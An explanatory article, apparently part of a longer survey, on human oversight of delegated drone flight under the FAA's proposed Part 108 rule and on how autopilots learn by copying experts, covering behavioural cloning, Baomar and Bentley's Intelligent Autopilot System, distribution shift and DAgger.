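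The German experiment showed signs of this. Each pilot flew six full missions in its second part, and Heilemann and colleagues report that the pilots trusted the unmanned aircraft so much that they kept their monitoring to a minimum. The researchers hadn't built failures into the planning program or the aircraft, so minimal monitoring may have been sensible in the simulator, but the experiment can't show how quickly the pilots would have noticed a failure. In earlier trials at the same institute, teams of up to five aircraft divided a mission among themselves. The researchers found that this much autonomy reduced the pilots' awareness and control, and made them complacent.

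An operator who notices a problem may still respond too late. A delivery aircraft flying at 20 metres per second towards a crane that isn't on its map might detect the crane 500 metres away and alert the operator, which leaves 25 seconds. If the operator takes 15 seconds to finish helping another aircraft, 10 to understand the alert and 3 to send a command, the aircraft hits the crane 3 seconds before the command arrives. The aircraft therefore has to stop or turn on its own, and the operator can help it find a new route afterwards.

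For less urgent decisions, designers can use grades like Miller's to agree in advance on how much authority the software will have. In its slides, NASA calls this a working agreement.

Letting the software act unless the operator objects is risky when the action could hurt someone, because a distracted operator doesn't object. It suits a return to base over empty ground, where doing nothing would usually be worse. For a new route over a town, it is safer for the software to wait for the operator's choice, as long as the aircraft can hover or circle in the meantime.

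Flexible delegation might also help people stay alert. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) lists potential benefits including better awareness, a more balanced workload and more accurate use of automation. The German experiment offers some support for this. When pilots added a task for one aircraft, they usually chose the task's place in the list themselves, although they could have left that to the program. People may therefore stay involved in planning if the interface makes it easy, but they may not keep watching once the plan is under way.

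Heilemann and colleagues want future experiments to include failures. They also plan to have software take the pilot's mental state and workload into account when it decides whether to intervene. Adding failures seems more useful, in training as well as in research. An operator who deals with a simulated bad plan every week has a reason to read the next plan, and their employer can measure how many of the bad plans they catch.

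### What the proposed US rule asks of people

In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for unmanned aircraft that fly too far away for a person on the ground to see them. The rule would cover deliveries, farming, surveys and similar work at or below 400 feet, with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) including their load. Companies now need individual waivers for many of these flights.

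The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 but has not issued a final rule, so the details could change. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026 and still had it on 3 December, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA missed the legal deadline of 7 December, as Ryan reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

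Under Part 107, the current rule for small unmanned aircraft, each flight has a remote pilot in command. The eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes that person "directly responsible for" the operation and its "final authority". The pilot doesn't have to steer during an automated flight. Rupprecht Law explains that they must be able to change the route or altitude, or order the aircraft to land immediately, and that they can do so through the automation.

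Part 108 would divide the pilot's job between two roles, which the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Part 108 calls whoever is responsible for the aircraft, usually a company, the "operator".

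According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the proposed text would give the supervisor "final authority" over the safety and security of all the company's unmanned flights. A coordinator would have "tactical oversight" and would need at least five supervised hours with the same make and model, plus five hours every 12 months to stay current. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

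The coordinator would give the automation high-level commands instead of flying the aircraft by hand, which the proposal calls simplified user interaction. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that a pilot's certificate doesn't suit such flights because the industry is relying more on technology and less on human intervention to keep them safe.

The proposal sets no single limit on how many aircraft a coordinator may supervise. Each manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would judge case by case any plan to fly several aircraft. According to Autonomy Global's (2025) summary, companies also must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal conditions and emergencies.

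### Do these duties match the evidence?

The evidence partly supports replacing manual control with high-level commands, since people gave instructions faster with plays and with the German planning program. A coordinator many miles away, relying only on a data link, would also be worse at correcting for gusts than the onboard automation.

However, the people in the second RoboFlag experiment did best when they could also set waypoints by hand. A coordinator limited to a fixed list of commands could find that none fits. It would be better to let them also enter a new waypoint or altitude, and have the software check it before the aircraft follows it.

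According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), drone companies and their associations objected that the proposal effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep the FAA's version for highly automated flights and add a category of low-risk flights in which a certificated pilot flies by hand or uses a simple preprogrammed route. The new category seems reasonable for a short inspection with one aircraft, but it wouldn't help one person supervise many.

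The coordinator's duty to intervene has the least evidence behind it. The FAA would reduce the need for fast reactions by requiring drones to automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded areas, but they might not see a small drone in time. The coordinator would be a poor backup because they may not know the other aircraft is there.

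Five hours of experience is probably enough to learn the commands, but not to learn how the aircraft fails. If an aircraft needs an urgent intervention once every 100 flight hours, a trainee has only about a 5% chance of seeing one in five hours. The proposal also requires training in knowledge and skills, which could teach trainees about failures if it includes simulated ones. A 14-hour working day is hard to justify for a job that is mainly watching for rare problems.

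Publishing a ratio of aircraft to coordinators for each model makes sense, because the number of aircraft one person can manage depends on how well that model flies without help. But manufacturers have a commercial reason to publish a high ratio. The FAA could ask for trials in which coordinators with the proposed number of aircraft face several failures at once, and set the ratio by how many failures they handle in time. The requirement to plan for emergencies gives the FAA a reason to do this.

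### Who is answerable when the aircraft chose the plan?

Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command answers to the FAA even if software chose the route. Commercial UAV News points out that Part 108 would move most of that responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. This fits delegated flight better, because the company chooses the software, the staff and the number of aircraft each person supervises.

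Suppose software reroutes a delivery aircraft to avoid a headwind. The new route crosses a school playground that nobody has marked as an area to avoid, and a motor fails there. The company would have to explain why the playground wasn't marked, because the proposal makes the company responsible for identifying hazards and reducing the risk from them. Blaming the software would be a poor excuse, because the company decided to let it choose the route.

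Other people might share the blame, depending on the cause. If the software broke a limit in the manufacturer's own manual, the manufacturer would be responsible for that. If the coordinator saw a warning and ignored it, they would be at fault too. Part 108 would cover only each party's duties to the FAA. A court would decide separately who has to compensate an injured child.

The proposal makes it harder to say how much to expect of the coordinator. Miller argued that a supervisor's authority should match their responsibility, but here the operations supervisor has the final authority while the coordinator watches the aircraft. It would be unfair to blame a coordinator who had 25 seconds to deal with the playground route while helping another aircraft, or whose interface offered no way to change the route. The fault would lie with whoever set the ratio or designed the interface.

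Investigators would need good records to sort this out. According to the FAA's fact sheet, the records companies must keep include the flight path, the purpose of the flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. Manufacturers would also have to collect flight data and keep it for at least two years. For a delegated mission, the records should also include the mission specification, the version of the planning software, each plan it proposed, who approved it, and when any warnings appeared on the screen. Otherwise investigators could find out where the aircraft went and who was on duty, but not whether that person had approved the route or had any chance to stop it.

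## How can an autopilot learn to fly by copying a pilot?

Engineers can extend an aircraft's automation through delegation or by training a policy on recordings of an expert. The simplest way to train on recordings is behavioural cloning, which fits the policy to a fixed record of the situations the expert faced and the actions they took.

The record is a long list of pairs. Each pair contains a situation $s_i$, such as the altitude, speed and pitch at one moment, and the action $a_i$ that the expert took, such as an elevator angle. A training program adjusts the policy's numbers, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss. The usual loss is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's:

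$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the policy's action in situation $s_i$. Suppose the pilot set the elevator to 2 degrees at one moment and 0 at the next, and the policy gives 1.5 and 0.1. The squared differences are 0.25 and 0.01, so the loss is 0.13. The program calculates how the loss would change if each number in $\theta$ were slightly larger, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times.

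The policy doesn't fly during this training. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) classes the method as passive because the expert makes all the demonstrations beforehand. That keeps training cheap and safe, but the loss doesn't measure whether the aircraft reaches a runway. It also gives every recorded moment the same weight. In an hour-long flight with ten records a second, a five-second flare supplies 50 of the 36,000 records, so a policy that never flared could still have a low loss.

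### Decision trees from a flight simulator

By 1992, an autopilot that learned by copying pilots had flown a complete simulated flight, including the landing. For *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) had three people each fly a simulated Cessna 30 times. The flight plan had seven stages: climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back towards the runway, line up, descend and land. The simulator recorded the state of the aircraft whenever someone moved a control, producing about 90,000 records.

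The policy was a set of decision trees, not a neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A program called C4.5 built the trees from the records. Under one takeoff tree, the autopilot left the elevator level if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise pulled back hard once the aircraft was moving. The autopilot acted on each decision after a delay, as a person would, so the nose usually rose to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own angle.

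The researchers did a lot of preparation by hand. They built four trees for each stage, one each for the elevator, ailerons, thrust and flaps, and wrote the code that determined when to change stages. They also made a separate autopilot for each person, because one person held altitude with the throttle and the other two used the elevator, and a mixture of the two methods might not work at all.

Reaction time caused another problem, because a pilot who pulls the stick is responding to what the aircraft was doing a second or more earlier. Sammut and colleagues therefore paired each action with the aircraft's state one to three seconds before it, depending on the pilot.

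The autopilot sometimes flew more smoothly than the pilot it copied, because C4.5 removes branches of a decision tree that have little data behind them, and this removed many of the pilot's careless movements. But careful pilots were less useful as teachers, because they gave few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The autopilot whose flight the researchers plotted had learned from a pilot who often had to correct course.

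During the descent, one tree mistakenly set full thrust whenever the airspeed was above 127 knots and lower thrust otherwise. High thrust and high speed went together in the recordings because the thrust caused the speed, but an autopilot following this rule would make a fast aircraft even faster and leave a slow one short of power. The researchers could find the error because the tree was readable. They ran C4.5 again, requiring at least 500 examples for each split, and the new rule reduced thrust as the aircraft approached the runway.

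Some of the trees were hard to read. Bain and Sammut (2001) reported in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that the rules for landing took up 8,542 lines of code. They also called the early clones brittle, since a clone could fail completely in a situation outside its training data.

They tried to fix both problems by learning goals and actions separately. One set of rules chose a goal, such as how far to raise the nose at a given height and distance from the runway. Another set predicted the effect of each control, so the autopilot could pick an elevator setting to reach the goal. For landing, this cut the code to 680 lines and the number of recorded flights from 30 to 5. However, the new clone could only approach the runway, not land as the old one could. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut later reused manoeuvres learned this way on a route that included new ones.

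### The Intelligent Autopilot System

Baomar and Bentley also separate goals from actions, but they use neural networks and a simulated airliner. Their Intelligent Autopilot System has 22 small networks for jobs such as moving the throttle or choosing a bank angle. Each network has a single layer of calculating units between its inputs and its output. The X-Plane flight simulator sends the networks flight data every 0.1 seconds, and they send back commands at the same rate.

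A conventional program called the Flight Manager decides which networks to use. It identifies the phase of flight from the aircraft's speed, its altitude and the distance to the next waypoint, and it sets the speed and altitude for each phase if the user hasn't done so. To decide when to start the descent, it uses a rule of thumb:

$$\text{distance in nautical miles} = \frac{(\text{cruise altitude} - \text{target altitude})/100}{\text{descent angle}}$$

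For a descent from 10,000 feet to 1,000 at 3 degrees, this gives 90/3 = 30 nautical miles. The networks therefore learn how to fly each phase, but a person wrote the rules for when each phase begins.

Two of the networks work together to hold an altitude. The first takes the altitude error and gives a desired climb rate. The second takes the difference between the desired and actual climb rates and gives a command to the elevator trim, which adjusts the tail so that the nose stays at a steady angle. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks, $h$ is the altitude and $v$ is the actual climb rate, the command $u$ is:

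$$u = f_2\big(f_1(h_{\text{commanded}} - h) - v\big)$$

Suppose the aircraft should be at 14,000 feet but is at 13,800, climbing at 300 feet per minute (the numbers are illustrative). If the first network turns the 200-foot error into a desired climb rate of 500 feet per minute, the second receives the difference between the desired and actual rates, 200 feet per minute, and trims the nose up. At 13,950 feet, the first network might output a desired rate of only 125 feet per minute. If the aircraft is still climbing at 300, the second receives −175 and trims the nose down before the aircraft overshoots.

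This is close to what a PID controller does. If both networks were straight lines with slopes $k_1$ and $k_2$, and $e$ were the altitude error, the command would be:

$$u = k_1k_2\,e - k_2\,v$$

These are the proportional and derivative terms, since the error shrinks at the climb rate $v$. Training can bend the two lines into curves, so that the response is no longer proportional to the size of the error.

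The design helps explain how the system can learn from so little data. The first network's input is the error rather than the altitude itself, so a network trained at 10,000 feet can also work at 32,000. But like a PID controller with fixed gains, the two networks have no direct information about the aircraft's speed or weight.

### One demonstration flight

The training data came from a single flight. Captain Khalid Al Hashmi, an Oman Air pilot with more than 9,000 hours of experience, flew a simulated Boeing 787 from London Heathrow to Birmingham. Earlier versions of the system had learned from Baomar, who isn't a pilot.

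The captain took off by hand and held the nose at 15 degrees. He then engaged the aircraft's ordinary autopilot to climb to 10,000 feet, hold 240 knots and follow the route. He left it engaged for most of the descent while he changed its speed setting and extended the flaps, then took full control at about 1,500 feet. On a 3-degree slope at 150 knots, the last 1,500 feet take about two minutes.

The trim and throttle movements recorded in the cruise therefore came from the ordinary autopilot. The networks for altitude, climb rate and speed learned largely from the kind of controller that Baomar and Bentley want to replace. That is a reasonable way to train a network, but it isn't evidence that the system learned a captain's skill at those tasks. The captain demonstrated only the takeoff, the flaps and the end of the approach by hand.

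### How well the system held its targets

In calm simulated flight, the system did well at simple holding tasks. Over 15 takeoffs, it held an average pitch of 15.24 degrees, compared with the captain's 15.17. Its average altitude was within one foot of each of three target altitudes, and its average speed was within 0.1 knots of each of three target speeds. The altitude oscillated slightly, which the averages do not show.

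The results for climb and descent were more mixed. The table gives the average rate in feet per minute, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rate varied) in brackets.

| Commanded rate | Intelligent Autopilot System | Ordinary autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 499 (64) | 414 (190) |
| 1,500 | 1,503 (74) | 1,327 (59) |
| 2,500 | 2,519 (113) | 2,347 (63) |
| −500 | −492 (57) | −486 (25) |
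| −1,000 | −989 (66) | −1,188 (25) |
| −2,000 | −1,996 (78) | −1,887 (44) |

The learned system's average rate was closer to the target than the simulated ordinary autopilot's in all six tests, but its rate varied more in five of them. The simulated autopilot missed four of the targets by more than 100 feet per minute on average, so beating it may be weak evidence that the learned system would beat the autopilots in real airliners.

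Baomar and Bentley also ran 16 equivalence tests, which check whether two averages differ by less than a margin the researcher chooses. A useful margin is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, so it should depend on the task. They used a margin of 0.8 in every test, whether the unit was feet, knots, degrees or feet per minute.

For climb rates, a margin of 0.8 feet per minute is far too strict. Five of the six tests failed to show equivalence, even though the learned system was closer to the target. The sixth result, that averages of −1,996 and −1,887 feet per minute were equivalent, must be a mistake because they differ by 109 feet per minute.

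A margin of 0.8 degrees is far too loose for lining up with the runway. Baomar and Bentley's safe zone extends only 0.05 degrees to each side of the centreline. At 10,000 feet from the point where the angle is measured, 0.05 degrees is about 9 feet and 0.8 degrees is about 140 feet. An autopilot could therefore miss the centreline by a dangerous distance and still pass as equivalent to the captain. The system did line up well in calm weather, where its average deviation was almost exactly zero, but the equivalence test adds no further evidence of this.

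### Landing in extreme wind

Baomar and Bentley's strongest claim is that their system can land in weather beyond the limits of ordinary autopilots and experienced pilots. They first simulated a 50-knot crosswind with gusts of up to 70 knots, strong turbulence and sharp changes in wind direction. The crosswind was at least twice the 25-knot limit for automatic landings in the Boeing 747-400.

The ordinary autopilot disengaged every time in this wind, so the researchers could compare the new system only with its own earlier version. To include the ordinary autopilot, they changed the wind direction from 90 degrees to 360, apparently making it mainly a headwind, and reduced the turbulence. An attempt succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 0.05 degrees of the centreline.

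| Part of the landing | Wind | Intelligent Autopilot System | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approach | Crosswind, strong turbulence | 10 of 10 | Earlier version: 4 of 10 |
| Final approach | 360 degrees, minor turbulence | 20 of 20 | Ordinary autopilot: 5 of 20 |
| Slowing on the runway | 360 degrees, minor turbulence, wet runway | 10 of 10 | Ordinary autopilot: 2 of 10 |

The differences are too large to be luck, so the learned system was better at staying on the centreline in this simulator. But the success counts can't show that it is safe. An autopilot that failed one landing in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The counts also cover only alignment, and an aircraft can stay on the centreline and still land hard enough to break its landing gear.

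The system wasn't tested head-to-head against a human pilot in these winds. The captain gave 38 knots as an example of a crosswind in which pilots may land, and agreed that the system could land in stronger ones. He had supplied the training data and co-founded the company that provided the training, so he wasn't an independent judge. Even so, he rated the system as an "intermediate" pilot and wanted to see it in a full-motion simulator and trained on more conditions and malfunctions.

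All the test flights took place in X-Plane, which also supplied the training data. If X-Plane models something incorrectly, such as how a 787 responds to a sudden gust just above the runway, the networks could learn to rely on the error and the tests wouldn't reveal it. Testing the networks in a second simulator with a different model of the aircraft would be an easy next step.

When conditions exceeded its limits, the ordinary autopilot disengaged and left the landing to the pilot, who could break off the approach. A system that keeps flying in a 70-knot gust may be useful if the pilot can't take over, but landing somewhere else is safer in most cases.

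### Do small networks solve the black-box problem?

Baomar and Bentley argue that small networks avoid the "black-box" problem of large ones because engineers can trace how each one works. The argument is a good one for a network with one input, since an engineer can plot $f_1$ as a curve and see the climb rate it gives for every altitude error from −5,000 to 5,000 feet. Engineers can also retrain one network without changing the others.

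The flaps network's only inputs are the altitude and the phase of flight, so anyone who reads the list can see that airspeed is missing. The captain fully extended the flaps at 1,890 feet on his way into Birmingham, and over ten flights the system did so at an average of 1,886 feet. But flaps have a maximum safe speed. If an aircraft were flying too fast at that height, the network would still extend them unless another part of the system prevented it. Like the thrust rule from 1992, the network copied something that coincided with the pilot's action rather than the reason for it.

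Engineers can't understand the whole system just by understanding each part. The oscillations in altitude come from two networks and an aircraft affecting one another, and they don't appear in either network's curve. Baomar and Bentley suspect the cause is that the trim network has to hold both altitudes and climb rates. They suggest using a separate network for each task, but they hadn't tested this. In a crosswind landing, several networks act at once while the Flight Manager switches between phases, so engineers would also have to test the combinations and the transitions between phases.

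Small networks are also limited in what they can learn. If a pilot corrects an altitude error more gently at low speed, a network that receives only the error can't copy that. A network with ten inputs might be able to, but checking every combination of just ten values per input would take ten billion checks.

The small networks are probably still the better choice for tasks like holding an altitude. Control engineers have long experience with chains of simple controllers, and much of it applies here. But the more a system resembles such a chain, the less it gains from learning, so its designers need to show that it can do something a well-tuned conventional controller can't. The wind tests offer some evidence of this, although X-Plane's ordinary autopilot may not have been well tuned for such weather.

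The system's later progress is hard to judge. Baomar founded Artificial Horizon, a company in Oman, and told the journalist Kelvey that development was continuing, but gave no details because of confidentiality agreements with several manufacturers.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

Test pilots' time is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from each recording. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) wanted a substitute for a pilot in the simulators that engineers use to design agile military aircraft. They chose two manoeuvres that reverse the aircraft's direction: the Split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through the lower half of a loop, and the chandelle, a climbing turn.

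The researchers started with demonstrations from Turkish Aerospace Industries and measured how fast the aircraft rotated about each of its three axes. A conventional controller then reproduced those rotations 56 times on a simulated F-16 at different speeds and altitudes, which turned a few demonstrations into 39,480 training samples.

A policy cloned from these samples drifted off course when it flew. Sever and colleagues improved it with a version of DAgger, in which the expert corrects the policy while it flies. After two rounds, the average squared error in the Split-S rotations fell from 0.154 to 0.011.

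They then moved the policy to a different simulated aircraft. The network had about 1.08 million adjustable numbers. They kept 976,402 fixed, to preserve what the network had learned about aircraft in general, and retrained the rest on one pilot demonstration of 669 samples. The error was 0.005 in the Split-S, lower than on the F-16, and 0.023 in the chandelle, compared with 0.005 on the F-16. These tests used the same speed and altitude as the demonstration, so they don't show whether one demonstration is enough for other conditions.

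When the researchers made the second aircraft heavier, the policy couldn't complete the manoeuvres. They repaired it with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The copied policy stayed fixed, and a second network learned to add a correction:

$$a = a_{\text{copied}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{correction}}$$

The reward was higher the longer the aircraft flew and the more closely its rotations matched the pilot's. A run ended if the rotations differed too much. The factor of 0.1 limits the second network to small corrections. For example, the elevator can move 25 degrees in either direction, so the correction can add at most 2.5 degrees. After one or two hours of training, the combined policy completed both manoeuvres on the heavier aircraft.

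This method needs no new demonstrations and is a sensible way to keep what the policy has already learned. Morales and Sammut had earlier used a similar idea in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, adding a period of exploration after the cloning. But the failure matters for safety, because an aircraft's weight changes with its load and as it burns fuel. The repair works only if engineers know about the change and can simulate it before the flight. Sever and colleagues didn't fly either policy on a real aircraft.

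Another way to save a pilot's time is to generate artificial demonstrations. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, started with 30 simulator recordings of one Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a pop-up attack, in which an F-16 climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives towards a target on the ground. They trained several networks to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands.

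The researchers scored the networks with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average command. With 16 measurements of the aircraft's state, including its speeds and accelerations, a network given only the current readings scored 0.73, and one also given the previous few readings scored 0.97. Without the speeds and accelerations, the scores fell to 0.32 and 0.67. Earlier readings help because a network can use them to estimate how fast something is changing.

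The artificial flights helped much less. They raised the weakest score from 0.32 to 0.46 but hardly changed the score of 0.67. When the networks had all 16 measurements, adding artificial flights made every one of them worse. The thirty recordings all came from one pilot and had the same starting point, so they contain limited information about flying, and a program that imitates them can't add anything the pilot never demonstrated.

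### Copying a computer instead of a pilot

Many drone researchers avoid the shortage of pilot data by training the autopilot to copy a control program instead of a person. According to *HyperDrone* (2026), learning from human demonstrations has become a leading method for robot arms and walking robots but hasn't spread as widely to aircraft. For drones with four rotors, a major trend is to copy a control program, called an expert policy, that has information the drone won't have in flight.

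*FalconWing* (2025) describes this approach for landing a small fixed-wing aircraft. In simulation, a conventional controller calculates each command from the aircraft's exact position and motion. The policy learns to give the same command from camera images and its own recent commands. Learning is useful here because the conventional controller can't fly from images. The controller can also supply as many examples as the researchers need, including ones in which the aircraft is off course. But the policy will copy any mistakes the controller makes, and its training is only as realistic as the simulated images and motion.

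A low error on recorded data is weak evidence that a policy can fly, whoever the expert is. Dantas and colleagues compared their networks' commands with recorded ones, but that comparison doesn't show that a network could complete the attack. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes cloned drone policies that matched an expert's recorded velocity commands almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.02 metres per second for the main one. The policies had mostly learned to repeat their previous command or the drone's current velocity, because the expert's next command was usually almost the same. When flying by themselves, they completed none of their 60 missions.

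## Why does a copied policy fail when it flies alone, and what repairs it?

A cloned policy learns only from situations that the expert reached. In flight, its own commands help determine which situations it meets next, so it may meet some that the expert never showed it. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in flight is called distribution shift.

Suppose a pilot records a hundred landing approaches and never strays more than 2 metres from the runway's centreline (the numbers are illustrative). A policy cloned from these recordings heads only half a degree too far left. At 50 metres per second, it drifts sideways by about 0.4 metres every second and is more than 2 metres off the line after 5 seconds. The recordings contain no examples from that far out, so training never penalised a wrong command there, and the policy might turn right, carry on or turn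 further left. If it turns further left, it reaches a position even less like those in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Pilots make small errors too, but they correct them. As Sammut's team found, careful pilots give few examples of how to do that.

More recordings of the same kind don't help much. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a person steered a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from the person's steering kept falling off, and extra laps of training data didn't reduce the falls because the laps were nearly all alike. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the recordings had no examples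 of getting free.

Distribution shift can also come from outside the policy, for example from a gust, a heavier load or low sun in the camera. The extra weight that made Sever and colleagues' policy fail was a shift of this kind. The repairs described here mainly deal with shift caused by the policy's own errors. They help with wind or weight only if the training flights include those conditions.

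### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and colleagues give upper limits on how much worse than the expert a copied policy can be. They divide a flight into $T$ decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the aircraft is outside its safe limits and 0 if it isn't. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty when the policy $\pi$ flies, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same quantity when the expert $\pi^*$ flies. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the flight.

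In behavioural cloning, $\varepsilon$ describes the policy's errors in situations from the expert's own flights. The limit, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work, is:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations the expert could have reached, so $\varepsilon$ applies, and the chance of a first mistake during the flight is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, $\varepsilon$ no longer limits the policy's errors. In the worst case, every remaining decision costs 1, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

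A flight of 100 seconds with ten decisions a second has $T = 1{,}000$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on recorded data. The limit on the extra cost is then $1{,}000^2 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$, which is the highest cost a flight can have. This level of agreement therefore doesn't rule out a policy that fails at every step when it flies alone.

This limit is pessimistic. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every decision, about 37% of flights contain no mistake. If one mistake ruined the rest of the flight, though, the policy would still lose about 370 of its 1,000 decisions on average. In some problems, the extra error does grow with the square of the flight's length, so doubling the length quadruples the extra error.

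The limit for a policy trained with DAgger uses an $\varepsilon$ that describes errors in the situations the policy itself reaches. It also needs a new quantity, $u$, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the flight if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To see why, imagine a series of flights. The expert makes every decision in the first flight. In each later flight, the policy makes one more decision before the expert takes over, until the policy makes all $T$. Each added decision raises the cost only if the policy chooses a different action from the expert, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and then by at most $u$. Over $T$ decisions, the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With the same numbers as before, the limit is $u \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = u$.

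This limit depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. In cruise at 10,000 feet, an expert might undo a wrong elevator command within two seconds, so $u$ would be at most 20. A metre above the runway or between two trees, one wrong command can cause a crash that no expert can undo, so $u$ can approach 1,000 and the limit is then no better than the one for cloning.

The theory also counts an action as either the same as the expert's or different. That works for a choice between buttons, but a network's elevator angle almost never matches a pilot's exactly. An engineer has to choose how large a difference counts as an error, and smaller differences can still add up. The theory's bounds help explain how errors grow with the length of a flight, but they can't give a failure rate for a real autopilot.

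### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce a policy's errors in the situations it reaches by itself. It works in rounds:

1. The expert flies, and a training program fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The policy flies. In early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions so that the flight doesn't go wrong immediately.
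3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in tests.

In the landing example, the cloned policy drifts left, and the expert labels the positions 3, 5 and 9 metres from the centreline with right turns. The next policy is trained on these examples of how to get back to the centreline.

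On the floating race track, DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. With an older method that mixes policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the early policies got stuck, the expert showed how to get free, and later policies learned to do it, though they still covered only about 70% of the average stage.

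DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one policy for which the limit $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant, holds. The guarantee requires the number of rounds to be roughly proportional to $uT$, which would be about 20,000 in the cruise example. It also requires the training error to have a single lowest point, but a neural network's training error generally has many low points.

The $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee is the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds. If no policy of the chosen kind can match the expert on that data, perhaps because the expert has a sensor that the policy lacks, further rounds won't help.

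DAgger depends on letting a half-trained policy make mistakes. In a simulator, the program restarts within seconds of a crash. A real aircraft could hit someone, and even a harmless crash stops the training until somebody repairs the aircraft. A safety pilot could take over before anything serious happens, but taking over early also keeps the policy out of the situations it most needs to learn from.

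A human pilot would also find the labelling difficult, because they would have to say how far they would have moved the stick while something else was flying, without feeling the aircraft respond. A program can label each situation instantly, and the aircraft researchers discussed below all ran DAgger in simulation with a program as the expert.

### An early attempt with a fixed-wing aircraft

Shukla (2020), in *Learning and Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried to replace a whole conventional autopilot with one small network. The aircraft was a simulated Skyhunter, a foam model with a wingspan of 1.8 metres. The conventional autopilot served as the expert. It chose the path, worked out the bank and pitch angles and moved the controls. The network had a single layer of 35 units between its inputs and outputs. It received 16 measurements, 12 of them distances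 to four waypoints, and directly commanded the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder.

The goal was to fly round the waypoints for 750 seconds, or about four and a half laps, which takes 15,000 decisions at 20 samples a second. Shukla trained a network to copy the expert until its error was almost zero, and held back some data to check that it hadn't just memorised the rest. In simulated flight, the network still flew far from the expert's path.

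Ordinary DAgger didn't produce a network that could fly the route either. Each training flight started at the beginning and stopped as soon as a safety check found a dangerous command or aircraft state, so a network that failed early would have collected little data about the later parts of the route. Shukla tried having the expert fly to a random point before handing over, so that training would cover the whole route. The method that finally worked trained the network on a limited window of flight time, then moved the window along until it had covered the whole route. This network could hold its altitude and speed and fly level turns for a sustained period.

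Shukla also flew a network on the real Skyhunter, in 15 flight tests between November 2019 and March 2020. This network was trained by reinforcement learning. Shukla had switched from imitation because it depended too heavily on the expert and the expert's physics-based design. The flights show that a small network can control a real aircraft's throttle and elevator, but they aren't evidence that a copied policy can.

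### A drone that repeated its last command

The cloned drone policies in *Aero-VPA* had the same gap between training error and flight performance, and they failed all 60 of their missions. Yeonseok Lee, who ran the study at the Korean company SLING AI, investigated why.

In each mission, a four-rotor drone flew through a simulated forest and had to visit three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 metres apart, without hitting a tree or running out of time. Its forward camera recorded colour and depth over a 73-degree field of view. The expert was a planning program that had the position of every tree, and Lee recorded about 5.5 million camera frames from flights it controlled. For each frame, the policy received the image, the direction and distance to the next waypoint, the drone's own motion and the last command the drone had sent.

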